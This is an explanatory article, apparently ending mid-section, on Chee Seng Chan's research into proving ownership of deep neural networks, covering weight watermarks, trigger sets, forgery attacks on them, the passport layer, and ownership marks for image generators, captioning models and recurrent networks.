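# Chee Seng Chan's research on proving ownership of deep neural networks

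## Why a model's owner needs proof, and how early watermarks were forged

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on example data until the program does its task well. The finished model is a file that anyone with a copy can run, and an ordinary model contains nothing that identifies who trained it. Ownership verification is any procedure for showing that a trained model belongs to a particular person. Since 2017, researchers have mostly done this by hiding a mark in the model during training, much as a digital watermark is hidden in a photograph.

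Chee Seng Chan is a full professor at Universiti Malaya in Kuala Lumpur, where he leads a team in computer vision and machine learning. He has worked on ownership verification since 2019, mainly with Lixin Fan of WeBank, a Chinese online bank, and Kam Woh Ng, who was at the same university when the work began and later moved to the University of Surrey. Qiang Yang joined them for the journal version of their main paper. Their best-known proposal is the passport, a secret input without which the network stops working well. They first argued for it as a way to stop thieves without going to court, and some months later as the remedy for a flaw in earlier marks, which a stranger could forge. The papers came out in this order:

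- May 2019: Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Digital Passport*, propose the passport for networks that classify images.
- December 2019: the same three present *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* at NeurIPS (2019), a large machine learning conference. The forgery experiments belong to this paper.
- 2021: Ong, Chan, Ng, Fan and Yang extend ownership marks to networks that generate images, at the computer vision conference CVPR.
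- 2022: Lim, Chan, Ng, Fan and Yang do the same for networks that write captions for pictures, in the journal *Pattern Recognition*.
- October 2022: Fan, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *DeepIPR*, publish the journal version of the passport work.
- October 2022: *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Intellectual Property Rights Protection* (2022) covers recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text.

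### The case for protecting a model

Training a network takes data, computing time and skilled people, while copying one takes almost none of these. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues gave the example of a very deep image classifier that took several weeks to train on the best graphics processors of the day. They expected marketplaces for trained models to appear, similar to app stores. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues described companies that already trained and tuned models for paying customers. Such a company has reason to worry that a customer will resell the model or share it beyond the terms of the licence.

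A useful ownership mark has to survive changes to the model. A fingerprint of the file, such as a short code computed from all the weights, fails because a thief can train the model a little further, which changes the weights and therefore the code, while the model still works. Adi and colleagues rejected fingerprints for this reason.

In *Digital Passport*, Fan and colleagues accepted all this but noted that a mark that survives only proves ownership. To stop the thief, the owner still has to rely on investigators and courts. Fan and colleagues wrote that this kind of protection might be "unreliable, costly and long-overdue". They hedged the claim and gave no cases or figures to support it, so it is better read as a motive for their work than as a finding.

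Their other, more distinctive argument is that a neural network can be built to work only for lawful users. Watermarking was first developed for pictures and films, which are passive and need a player or viewer to process them. A neural network does the processing itself, so its maker can make it fail for everyone else, which is impossible with a photograph already on the screen. They tested protected networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. With a wrong passport, the networks classified only about 10% of the images correctly, no better than guessing. A stolen copy is then useless to the thief, so the owner doesn't need to go to court.

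### Marks in the weights and marks in the answers

Uchida and colleagues, at the Japanese firm KDDI Research and the National Institute of Informatics, made what they believed to be the first attempt to watermark a deep network. Their method, a weight watermark, embeds a string of bits in the network's weights, and the owner reads it out with a secret key. Chan's group calls such methods feature-based.

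The owner picks one convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image. Reordering the filters does not change what the network computes, so the method averages over them to get a list w of M numbers. The owner generates a secret random table X, with one row of M numbers for each bit of the string. To read bit j, the owner multiplies row j by w, entry by entry, and adds the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.

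Training needs a smooth version of this yes-or-no step. The method therefore passes the sum through the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

yⱼ = σ(Σᵢ Xⱼᵢ wᵢ)

The training loss, the quantity that training drives down, becomes E₀ + λR. Here E₀ is the usual loss for the task, λ is a small constant (0.01 in the experiments), and R is the cross-entropy between the extracted values yⱼ and the owner's bits bⱼ:

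R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)]

R is near zero when every yⱼ is close to its bit, and it grows without limit as any yⱼ approaches the wrong bit. Training therefore pushes the weights towards values that do the task and also encode the string. Many settings of a large network's weights work about equally well, so the extra term only has to steer training towards one that also encodes the string.

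Uchida and colleagues noted that the formula is a single-layer perceptron's, the simplest possible classifier, with the roles of w and X exchanged. A perceptron would normally take w as data and learn X, but embedding the watermark changes w and keeps X fixed. The 2019 forgery in effect restores the usual roles by keeping w fixed and learning X.

The mark did well by the standards of 2017. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to carry a 256-bit string, embedded with a randomly drawn key, had an error rate of 7.97%, against 8.04% for an unmarked one. When the researchers instead wrote the string into a finished network without regard to its task, the error rate passed 10% before all the bits were correct. They then tried to damage the mark. Fine-tuning, which means training the stolen model further, caused no bit errors, whether it used the original pictures or a different collection. Pruning, which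 sets the smallest weights to zero to make a model more compact, left all 256 bits readable after removing 65% of the layer's weights. At 80%, two bits were wrong, which an error-correcting code would easily repair.

Both are removal attacks, in which the thief changes the model to try to make the owner's mark unreadable. The watermark resisted a third removal attack less well. When the researchers embedded a second 256-bit string on top of the first, they corrupted 30.9% of the first string's bits in the smallest of three layers and 0.4% in the largest. The smallest was also the layer that had come through fine-tuning and pruning unharmed. They left a more robust version for future work.

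Checking a weight watermark requires access to the model's weights (white-box verification), which a thief who offers the model as an online service will not provide. Adi and colleagues used a trigger set for black-box verification, which requires only sending inputs and reading outputs. They assigned random classes to 100 abstract images (one was labeled "automobile") and added two of them to every training batch. The marked network learned all 100 labels, while an unmarked network matched 7% of them on CIFAR-10, about what chance would give. The watermark did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, which was 93.81% with it and 93.42% without it.

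The trigger set also survived further training, within limits. Networks that learned it from the start kept roughly the same score on it through four kinds of fine-tuning. Retraining a network for a new task lowered the score more. A CIFAR-10 model retrained on another picture collection, STL-10, still gave 72% of the odd answers. A model moved from the much larger ImageNet collection to CIFAR-10 gave 24%, which is still far above chance with a thousand classes to choose from.

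### Forging a second mark

All of these tests assume that the thief wants to remove the owner's mark. In an ambiguity attack, the thief leaves it in place and forges a second mark that also passes verification. The owner can show a judge how to use a key to extract a bit string from the model, but the accused can do the same with a different key and string, so both have equal claims to the model. Adi and colleagues had already noted that the weight watermark did not explicitly deal with fraudulent claims of ownership.

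Fan and colleagues showed that a false claim of ownership is easy to make. The forger makes up a bit string, then searches for a key that extracts it from the model's weights. The weights stay frozen during the search, so the model's accuracy doesn't change.

An example with three weights shows why the search succeeds. Let w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), and suppose the owner's key has the row (1, 1, 1). The sum is 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so the owner reads a 1. A forger who wants a 0 instead can use the row (−1, 0, 0), which gives −0.2 and therefore a 0. If −0.2 is too close to the threshold, the row (−100, 0, 0) gives −20, and the sigmoid of −20 is practically zero. The forger does this without changing the weights. Each bit has its own row, so the forger can set each one independently.

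A forger doesn't even need a proper search to find a key. They can draw each row at random and, if it gives the wrong bit, reverse the sign of every number in it, which flips the sign of the sum and corrects the bit. A 256-bit string takes 256 sums and some sign changes, and the resulting key consists of random-looking numbers, like the owner's.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the forged 256-bit marks passed with 100% detection. Fan and colleagues called the computation required minor, and the forger needed none of the original training data. Forging should take little computation even for a model that was expensive to train, because the amount depends on the size of the key and the layer, and hardly on how long the owner trained the model.

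Trigger sets could be forged in a similar way. The forger again leaves the model unchanged and looks for inputs on which it gives the answers the forger wants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks* (2021) describes an attacker who alters pictures of apples, almost invisibly, until a CIFAR-10 model classifies every one as an airplane. The attacker then presents the altered pictures as a secret trigger set. Researchers had long known that small changes to a picture can fool a classifier, so the forger can use existing tools.

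Fine-tuning did not reveal which mark was genuine, because the genuine mark did not outlast the forged one. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the marked networks, detection of the forged trigger set was slightly better than detection of the original, and they could not tell who the owner was from the results for either kind of mark. This is to be expected, because both marks are properties of the same weights, and weights that change too little to lose the owner's mark may well change too little to lose the forger's. Years of work on making marks hard to remove therefore do not help with this problem.

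One of the conference paper's three NeurIPS reviewers called current methods' vulnerability to ambiguity attacks an important weakness. Researchers have since tested new watermarks against rival ownership claims, though they define these attacks differently. The 2021 study distinguishes an ambiguity attack, which leaves the model unchanged, from ownership piracy, in which the thief retrains the model to carry a second watermark. Piracy is much harder for the thief. Adi and colleagues tried it in 2018 with a second set of 100 images, and after fine-tuning, the second watermark had weakened considerably while the owner's was intact.

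More recent papers often test piracy but call it ambiguity. *DeepTracer* (2025) tests an attacker who uses a fifth of the training data to embed a counterfeit mark in a stolen model and the rest to copy the model through queries. In the final copies, the owner's mark succeeded at least 95% of the time and the counterfeit at most about 11%. That is a good result against a thief who has to embed a mark, but the test doesn't cover one who only searches for a key. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to addressing ambiguity. It considers both a thief who adds a second mark and one who works backwards from the marked model to produce a supposed original. Its remedy is to ask both parties for an unmarked original and a version with a single mark, which exposes the thief because the thief's "original" still contains the owner's mark.

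### Why a second mark is always possible

The flaw extends beyond the two methods that Fan and colleagues attacked. Their Proposition 1 applies to any scheme in which the mark a claimant presents does not affect the model's measured fidelity, which is how closely its accuracy matches its expected accuracy. For any such scheme, a process for making a second valid mark always exists. In the toy case, the model classifies pictures equally well whether the judge holds the owner's row or the forger's, so the judge cannot use its accuracy to tell who owns it.

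The proposition guarantees that a second mark exists, but not that one is easy to find or that a court would accept it. Adi and colleagues had required owners to publish a locked commitment to their trigger set beforehand, for instance on a time-stamped public ledger, so that nobody could make up a key after seeing the model. So the forgeries work as described against a verifier who checks only whether the key fits.

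The idea came from image watermarking, where it was more than twenty years old. In *Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?* (1997), researchers at Northern Illinois University and IBM presented counterfeiting schemes that let several people claim an image that was already watermarked. They concluded in the abstract that without standard rules for the procedure, "anyone can claim ownership of any watermarked image". In the journal version, *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques* (1998), Craver, Memon and colleagues introduced the term "invertibility" for the property that makes this counterfeiting possible, and proposed noninvertible schemes to prevent it. Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja made the general point in *Digital Image Watermarking* that a mark nobody can erase does not necessarily establish ownership.

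Early work on neural networks had adopted watermarking from this literature, but not its warning. *FedSOV* (2023), a later proposal for marking models that several parties train together, credits Fan's group with being the first to bring the ambiguity attack to models. The group also adopted the defense from this literature, again making use of a difference between networks and pictures. A picture looks the same whichever key is used to check it, but a network's accuracy can be made to depend on the key. A forged key would then be exposed even if it produced a perfectly good bit string, because the model would stop working.

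## The passport layer and its three verification schemes

Chan's group made a network's accuracy depend on a key by changing the step that follows a convolution. Each filter in a convolutional layer turns its input into one grid of numbers, called a channel. A normalisation layer then usually brings each channel into a standard range, multiplies it by a scale factor γ and adds a bias β. Both γ and β are learned during training and stored in the model file with the other weights.

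Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, put a passport layer there instead. It also multiplies and adds, but it computes the two numbers from the preceding filters W and a secret passport P:

γ = Avg(W ∗ P_γ), β = Avg(W ∗ P_β)

The star stands for convolution. Each filter slides over P_γ as it would over a picture, producing a grid of numbers whose average is the channel's scale factor, γ. The same steps with P_β give the bias, β. The layer then applies the same filters to the real picture, multiplies each channel of the result by its γ, and adds its β.

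The passport stays fixed during training, so γ and β change only when the filters change. Training therefore produces filters that do the task well with this one passport. A different passport produces different scale factors and biases from the same filters, and the errors spread through the rest of the network.

Convolving and averaging are both sums, so each γ is the filter's weights multiplied by the matching entries of the passport's average patch and summed, ignoring the edges of the grid. For a filter with weights (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), an average patch of (1, 1, 1) gives γ = 0.5, and a patch of (−1, 0, 0) gives γ = −0.2. These are the same sums as in the forged weight watermark, except that the network has to run on the result, which only the judge used in that case.

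### Making a passport

A passport must have the same shape as the layer's usual input, because the same filters slide over it. In *Digital Passport*, Fan and colleagues compared three ways to make one. Random numbers between −1 and 1 are hard to guess, but nothing links them to a person or company. A single picture, such as a logo, provides that link, but a thief could try a similar picture. In the third method, the owner feeds N pictures through a trained network of the same design and records the grids of numbers (feature maps) that each picture produces at each layer. For each passport layer, the owner then picks one of the N pictures at random and uses its feature maps from that layer as the passport. With L passport layers, there are N^L possible combinations.

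The group took 20 pictures from the test data for the later experiments, according to the code page for *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019). Three passport layers with one picture each would allow 8,000 combinations, few enough for a thief who knew the pictures to try them all. The owner therefore has to keep secret both the set of pictures and which one each layer uses.

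The May paper also explains why the layer computes both numbers. When the passport set only the scale factor, a thief with the training data could restore almost the full 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When it set the bias, or both numbers, the thief's ResNet (a deep image classifier) stayed roughly 23 to 27 points below the protected one. On AlexNet, a smaller, older classifier, the gap was 12 to 19 points. Fan and colleagues labelled these three versions of the layer V1 to V3. In December they reused the labels for three ways of handling the passport. From here on, V1 to V3 refer to the December schemes.

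Chan and colleagues also tried adding passports to a finished network and training it further. The scale factors and biases fluctuated widely and the final accuracy was lower, so an owner has to plan for the passport before training begins.

### A signature in the signs

A network that works with a passport doesn't yet name anyone. The owner therefore also writes a bit string, the signature, into the signs of the scale factors. Each channel i gets a target bᵢ of +1 or −1, and training adds a penalty, the sign loss:

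R = Σᵢ max(γ₀ − γᵢbᵢ, 0), with γ₀ = 0.1

Suppose the owner wants a plus sign in three channels whose scale factors are currently 0.25, 0.04 and −0.2. The first contributes nothing, because 0.1 − 0.25 is negative. The second has the right sign but is too close to zero, so it contributes 0.06. The third has the wrong sign and contributes 0.3. The total is 0.36, and training can lower it only by raising the second and third values until they reach 0.1.

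In one trained AlexNet, the first eight scale factors were −0.1113, 0.2344, 0.2494, 0.4885, −0.1021, 0.3889, −0.1225 and −0.3401. Three of the four negative factors are just below −0.1, where the penalty stops. Reading each negative factor as 0 and each positive one as 1 gives the binary number 01110100, or 116, which is the ASCII code for "t". AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels, so it can hold 32 characters.

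### Who holds the passport

| | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer receives | Model and passport | Model only | Model only |
| Owner keeps secret | Passport, shared with customers | Passport | Passport and trigger set |
| Check in a dispute | Run the model with the passport, read the signature | Get the weights, add the passport layers, check accuracy and signature | Query with the trigger set, then check as in V2 |
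| Extra training time, AlexNet / ResNet-18 | 27% / 18% | 125% / 116% | 153% / 127% |
| Extra time in use | About 10% | None intended | None intended |

V1 is closest to the original idea of a model that fails for thieves. Every customer has to keep the passport safe and supply it each time the model runs. But a customer who resells the model can hand over the passport too, and resale was one of the reasons for wanting protection.

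With V2, the owner trains two branches that share their filters. One uses ordinary learned scale factors and biases, and the other computes them from the passport. Each training step runs the images through both branches and adds up their losses, including the sign loss for the passport branch. The owner then ships only the ordinary branch, which needs no passport, so a stolen copy works as well as a customer's. V2 therefore gives up the ability to prevent unauthorized use, which Fan and colleagues had called the passport's most prominent advantage over watermarks, and the owner must again rely on investigators and courts.

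Adding the passport layers also requires the suspect model's weights, which is why V3 includes a trigger set. With it, the owner can first query a suspicious online service and collect enough evidence to demand the weights.

The two branches roughly double the training time, and on ResNet-50, a larger network, V2 and V3 added 182% and 191% to it. Fan and colleagues considered this acceptable because the owner trains the model once, while customers run it constantly. Batch normalisation, the usual method, keeps running averages over the training pictures, and these do not work when two branches share a network. V2 and V3 therefore need group normalisation, which does not use running averages but was less accurate in these experiments.

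### Accuracy and survival

Fan and colleagues tested AlexNet with passports after its last three convolutions, and ResNet-18 with passports in its last block. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. These are the accuracies in percent with valid passports, next to unprotected baselines with the same normalisation:

| | Batch baseline | V1 | Group baseline | V2 | V3 |
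|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.12 | 90.91 | 90.88 | 89.44 | 89.15 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.85 | 94.62 | 93.65 | 93.41 | 93.26 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 68.26 | 68.31 | 65.09 | 64.09 | 63.67 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.25 | 75.52 | 72.06 | 72.15 | 72.10 |

V1 lowers accuracy by less than one point. V2 and V3 lower it only slightly more relative to the group normalisation baseline, but on CIFAR-100 they fall between four and five points below the batch normalisation baseline in the first column, which is the relevant comparison for an owner who would otherwise have used batch normalisation.

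The researchers then tested removal attacks by fine-tuning the protected networks for a new task, either the other CIFAR collection or Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. Signature detection never fell below 99.9%. They suggested that a scale factor γ rarely crosses zero because, as it approaches zero, the channel's output shrinks, and so does the gradient (the signal that tells training how to change the weights). They didn't prove this, and it is at best half an explanation, because the gradient that passes back through the scaled channel shrinks with γ but the gradient on γ itself doesn't.

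After fine-tuning, protected networks were less accurate than unprotected ones. After moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 reached 63.84% with V2 and 63.61% with V3, against 69.40% without protection. On Caltech-101, V2 and V3 lost three to four points, and V1 lost more, reaching 72.13% against 78.98%. Networks that started from CIFAR-100 did better, with V2 and V3 losing two to three points at most. The lower accuracy would affect thieves, but also honest customers who adapt the model to their own pictures.

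After 60% of the weights were pruned, signature detection was still near 100%, while the network's accuracy had dropped by 5 to 25 points. The trigger set in V3 was much more fragile. Every trigger image produced the prearranged answer at first, but after fine-tuning from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, only 24.67% did so on AlexNet and 12.50% on ResNet-18. A thief who retrains the model may therefore escape detection in V3's query stage, leaving the owner with little evidence to support a request for the weights.

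### Attempts to forge a passport

Random passports again did no better than guessing, which on CIFAR-100 means an accuracy of about 1%.

A forger who has the training data is a more serious threat, because they can freeze the filters and train the scale factors and biases to do the task. On CIFAR-10 this attack reached at best 84% accuracy for AlexNet and 70% for ResNet-18, and on CIFAR-100 it reached 44% and 35%. A network with 84% accuracy is still quite useful, so the protection against theft is weaker here than the results with random passports suggest. The gap is still evidence of ownership, because AlexNet reaches 90.91% with the genuine passport.

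The researchers also changed the signature. With the correct string, "this is an example signature", AlexNet classified 90.89% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 82.83% with a partly garbled version, which began "thhs iB an", and to 11.44% with a completely wrong one.

Fan and colleagues added their hardest test after a NeurIPS reviewer found a single style of reverse engineering unsatisfactory. The reviewer proposed an attack that freezes the weights and moves as far as possible from the original passport while losing as little accuracy as possible. Fan and colleagues ran it with an insider who knows both the passport and the signature. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about 5 points when the insider changed 10% of the signs, and by about 50 when the insider changed half of them. When the insider kept every sign, the new passport passed with a negligible loss of accuracy.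 Fan and colleagues replied that the signature would then still identify the owner, which is reasonable if it spells out a name but much less convincing if it is a string of random bits that both sides can produce.

### Does forgery have to fail?

The formal argument is Proposition 2. It states that nobody can forge a mark for a scheme if two conditions hold:

1. The measured fidelity depends on the passport that the claimant presents.
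2. Every forged passport moves the accuracy by more than a set tolerance, ε_f.

The proposition is true almost by definition. Fan and colleagues count an ambiguity attack as successful only if the model stays within the tolerance, and the second condition rules that out. Whether the proposition applies to real networks therefore depends on whether they meet this condition, which covers every possible forged passport. The insider's passport with unchanged signs violates the condition as literally stated. A narrower version, in which every passport with a different signature ruins the accuracy, might still hold.

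Unless some filters duplicate one another, a forger can find a passport that produces any chosen set of scale factors. AlexNet's last convolution has 256 filters with 2,304 weights each, so the forger has 256 equations to satisfy and can freely choose the 2,304 numbers in the average patch. The forger therefore only has to find scale factors with different signs that also let the network work.

The experiments show that certain searches failed to find them, which doesn't prove that none exist. The reverse-engineering attack also failed to find values that certainly exist. The owner's own scale factors and biases give AlexNet 90.91% with the same frozen filters, but the search stopped at 84%. A better search might score higher. Another NeurIPS reviewer made much the same objection, that a forger who knows how verification works could "easily" learn a qualifying passport with the weights fixed.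 According to the NeurIPS record, the chair recommended acceptance after a long discussion of ambiguity attacks, and the authors' reply settled most concerns. Chen (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport Based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, later forged valid passports with less than a tenth of the training data.

Fan and colleagues set the tolerance at 3% for AlexNet and 20% for ResNet-18 after seeing how well the forgeries did. The first reviewer called this "very ad hoc" and asked how training could guarantee the second condition if nobody knew the tolerance yet. The choice for ResNet-18 is particularly hard to justify. With a valid passport, the network came within a quarter of a point of its CIFAR-10 baseline, so honest owners hardly needed 20 points. A forger would have needed only about 75% accuracy to succeed, and the best forgery reached 70%. The insider's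 5-point loss from changing a tenth of the signs exceeds AlexNet's limit, but a loss of that size would be well within ResNet-18's.

A strict limit is also a problem, because a thief may damage the model. Pruning 60% of the weights can lower accuracy by more than 3 points even with the true passport, so a judge would need a new target accuracy for each altered copy. The definition doesn't specify how to choose it.

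The abstract of the journal version, *DeepIPR*, describes the same passport schemes and the same two goals, resistance to removal and to forgery. The clearest additions are in the public code. The code page for *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* records that Fan and colleagues added an ImageNet experiment and a sign-flipping attack in September 2022, shortly before the journal issue appeared. ImageNet is a far harder test than CIFAR, whose images are tiny.

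### Passports next to the earlier marks

Passports make forgery harder, but they also make more work for the owner and the judge. The second NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that checking a passport requires a set of test pictures, which watermarks don't need, and doubted that people would accept the extra complexity in practice. The detection rates in the table are for networks that Fan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned for CIFAR-100.

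| | Weight watermark | Trigger set | Passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights | Queries only | Weights and test pictures; V3 can start with queries |
| What a forger must find | A key that reads a new string from the unchanged weights | Inputs that the unchanged model answers as the forger wishes | A passport with a new signature that keeps accuracy within the tolerance |
| Detection after fine-tuning | 100% | 25% | 99.9% to 100% |
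| Main cost | One extra term in the training loss | Extra images in the training batches | 18% to 153% more training time on the two smaller networks; about 10% more time in use with V1; group normalisation with V2 and V3 |

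## Ownership marks for image generators, captioning models and recurrent networks

Fan and colleagues designed the passport for networks that classify images. From 2020 to 2022, Chan and his co-authors worked on models with other kinds of output. A trigger set of deliberately wrong labels doesn't work for an image generator, which has no labels, or for a captioning model, which writes a sentence. Recurrent networks lack the convolutional filters from which a passport layer computes its scale factors. They read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory, the hidden state, from each step to the next.

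The weight watermark also works in image generators, but it can still be forged. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks*, Ong, Chan and colleagues (2021) embedded Uchida's watermark in two generators and read it back without errors. They then forged a second string with a new key and read that back without errors too.

### Image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator makes pictures, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Customers only need the generator, so Ong and colleagues put their marks in it. They tested three designs. DCGAN draws pictures from a list of random numbers, SRGAN enlarges small pictures to four times their width and height, and CycleGAN turns one kind of picture into another, here colour-coded street maps into street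 photographs.

For black-box verification, the owner trains the generator to draw a visible logo on its output whenever it receives a special input. DCGAN's normal input z is a list of 128 numbers from a standard normal distribution, so nearly all of them lie between −3 and 3. The trigger changes a few of them:

f(z) = z ⊙ b + c(1 − b)

Here b is a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The formula keeps the original number where b is 1 and replaces it with the constant c where b is 0. Ong and colleagues replaced five numbers with −10, creating an input that a customer would practically never send by accident. When they tried c = 0, an ordinary value, the generator did not distinguish triggers from normal inputs and its pictures became useless. SRGAN and CycleGAN take pictures as input, so their trigger is a picture with a square of random noise pasted onto it.

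The target y is the picture that the generator would otherwise have made, with the logo pasted on. Training compares it with the actual output for the trigger input x:

L_w = 1 − SSIM(G(x), y)

SSIM (structural similarity) measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 when they are identical. The full loss adds λL_w and the sign loss from the passport work to the generator's usual loss. A larger λ gives a clearer logo but worse pictures, and Ong and colleagues chose λ = 1.

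The sign loss writes a signature into the normalisation layers for white-box verification. DCGAN has 448 suitable channels, enough for 56 characters, and CycleGAN has room for 656 characters. The method uses no passport, and the scale factors are ordinary learned numbers in the model file, so a stolen generator works as well as a customer's.

Neither mark did measurable harm to the pictures. FID, the usual score for generated images, compares them statistically with real ones, and lower is better. On CIFAR-10 it was 26.54 without marks and 26.27 with both. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, it went from 58.34 to 56.64. This is a slight improvement, though Ong and colleagues described it as a slight drop in performance. The differences on both datasets are smaller than the variation they reported. SRGAN and CycleGAN also scored about the same with the marks as without them. Training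 DCGAN took 26% longer with the marks, but using it took no extra time.

The logo was less durable than the signature. These are its SSIM scores, of which Ong and colleagues considered anything above 0.75 unambiguous:

| | Before any attack | After fine-tuning | After overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| SRGAN | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| CycleGAN | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

In the overwriting attack, the thief trains the generator to draw a different logo by the same method. Ong and colleagues stressed that this also damaged the generator. DCGAN's FID rose to about 36, but CycleGAN's output barely worsened, as the share of pixels that a separate network recognised correctly fell from 0.58 to 0.57. A thief could therefore replace the logo on such a model with almost no loss of quality, and the owner would lose the evidence obtained by querying it. The signature survived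 both attacks with every bit correct.

Ong and colleagues tested forgery by considering an insider who knows the signature and tries to change it. Flipping a random 10% of the signs raised DCGAN's FID from 26 to 91 and left obvious flaws in the pictures. But random flipping is the crudest way to change a signature, and the result doesn't cover a thief who retrains the generator to work with new signs.

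### Captioning models

In *Protect, Show, Attend and Tell* (2020; published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2022), Lim, Chan and colleagues first tried adding the passport itself to a simplified version of *Show, Attend and Tell*, a well-known captioning model. In this model, a convolutional network turns the picture into numbers, and an LSTM, a common type of recurrent cell, writes the caption word by word. The table gives CIDEr-D scores on two standard picture collections. These scores measure how well the captions agree with those that people wrote. The last two rows are for the group's new method.

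| | MS-COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 94.30 | 41.80 |
| Genuine passport | 84.45 | 28.22 |
| Forged passport | 83.00 | 26.50 |
| Genuine key, added | 91.40 | 40.07 |
| Genuine key, multiplied | 91.60 | 40.17 |

In the group's own experiment, the passport lowered the score by a tenth on MS-COCO and by a third on Flickr30k, and a forged passport worked almost as well as the genuine one. This is a serious problem for the method because Proposition 2 assumes that every forged passport spoils the model's performance. Lim and colleagues pointed to the differences between choosing a label and writing a sentence, but this explains little.

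Their replacement is a secret key of 512 numbers, one for each number in the hidden state. Before writing each word, the model either adds the key to the hidden state from the previous word or multiplies the two entry by entry. In the multiplied version, every entry of the key is 1 or −1. If the hidden state is (0.5, −0.3, 0.8) and the key is (1, −1, −1), the cell receives (0.5, 0.3, −0.8). With the wrong key (1, 1, −1), it receives (0.5, −0.3, −0.8), so the middle number has the wrong sign. The error recurs at every word, and each bad word affects the next.

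The owner makes the key from a piece of text. Similar texts give similar keys (the codes for "A" and "C" differ in one bit), so the method also multiplies the bits by a random list of 1s and −1s generated from a seed. This only helps against a forger who doesn't have the seed, because two texts scrambled with the same seed still differ in the same places as before.

The signature is also in the hidden state, in the signs of its numbers, and the owner reads it by running a picture through the model. Lim and colleagues put it there because they had found a simple attack on signatures in the weights. A thief can reorder a layer's channels and reorder the next layer's connections to match. The model's output stays the same, but the signs are now in a different order and no longer spell the owner's name. The same attack should work on the passport's signature and on the one that Ong and colleagues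 put into GANs. The hidden state may not be safe either, since a thief can reorder an LSTM's units in the same way, as long as they reorder the key too.

A random key of 1s and −1s matches the genuine key in about half its positions. Even a forged key that matched in 75% of positions cut the multiplied version's CIDEr-D score on MS-COCO by almost half. For one photograph, the model produced "a man is standing in a living room" with the genuine key, but with the 75% key it produced "a man and a man and a man" and kept repeating the phrase to the end of the caption. The damage was sometimes milder. "Two dogs are running in the grass" became "two dogs are running", which is still usable. On Flickr30k, forged keys shortened the multiplied version's captions from 9.3 to 7.7 words on average. In the added version, they doubled the length to 18.6 words, mostly through repetition.

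The key did less for two stronger captioning models, again scored on MS-COCO:

| | No protection | Genuine key | Forged key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | 111.13 | 101.93 | 84.33 |
| SCST | 111.33 | 101.87 | 90.53 |

Scores fall by more than nine points for legitimate users of these models. A thief who uses a forged key with SCST gets captions about as good as those the simpler model produces with its genuine key.

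Fine-tuning was also a bigger problem than it had been for passports. When Lim and colleagues retrained a model from one picture collection on the other, the share of correct signature bits fell from nearly 100% to between 70% and 73%. Over 512 bits, that is still far above chance. But if the errors fall at random, only about 6% of eight-bit characters would be intact, so the owner's name would be unreadable. Lim and colleagues acknowledged the limitation and argued that the owner could still rely on the key.

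An attacker who knows the key, the data and the training procedure can also retrain the model with a new key and signature. When Lim and colleagues tested this, the multiplied version's score on MS-COCO fell only from 91.60 to 89.6, and 68% of the original signature bits remained. They conceded that a model is difficult to protect in this case, and that this is an obstacle to releasing one openly.

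The method lengthened training on MS-COCO only slightly, from 20 hours and 10 minutes to 20 hours and 31 minutes. As with passports, the owner has to choose between giving customers the key and building it into the model. If the owner builds it in, a stolen copy works normally.

### Recurrent networks for text

Zhi Qin Tan, Hao Shan Wong and Chan, all at Universiti Malaya, wrote *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Intellectual Property Rights Protection*. Their key is a sequence, such as a sentence, in the same form as the network's normal input. The network processes the key alongside the input, and the result controls how much of the input it retains. They call this mechanism the Gatekeeper.

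Recurrent cells already contain gates, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that decide how much information to pass on. The Gatekeeper adds one more at each step t:

gₜ = σ(W kₜ + U hᵏₜ₋₁ + b)

Here kₜ is the current item of the key, hᵏₜ₋₁ is the hidden state the network has built up from the key so far, and σ is the sigmoid function. The cell then multiplies its hidden state for the real input by gₜ. An LSTM has a second memory, the cell state, which the Gatekeeper multiplies by gₜ too. A GRU, a simpler recurrent cell, has only the hidden state. The weights W and U and the biases b come from the LSTM's forget gate or the GRU's reset gate, so the Gatekeeper adds no weights to the model.

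With the genuine key, most gate values are close to 1 and the memory passes through almost unchanged, but with a counterfeit key most are lower and the loss builds up over successive steps. If a gate value stayed at 0.8, for example, a memory would shrink to about a tenth of its size after ten steps. The captioning key, by contrast, applies the same fixed change at every step.

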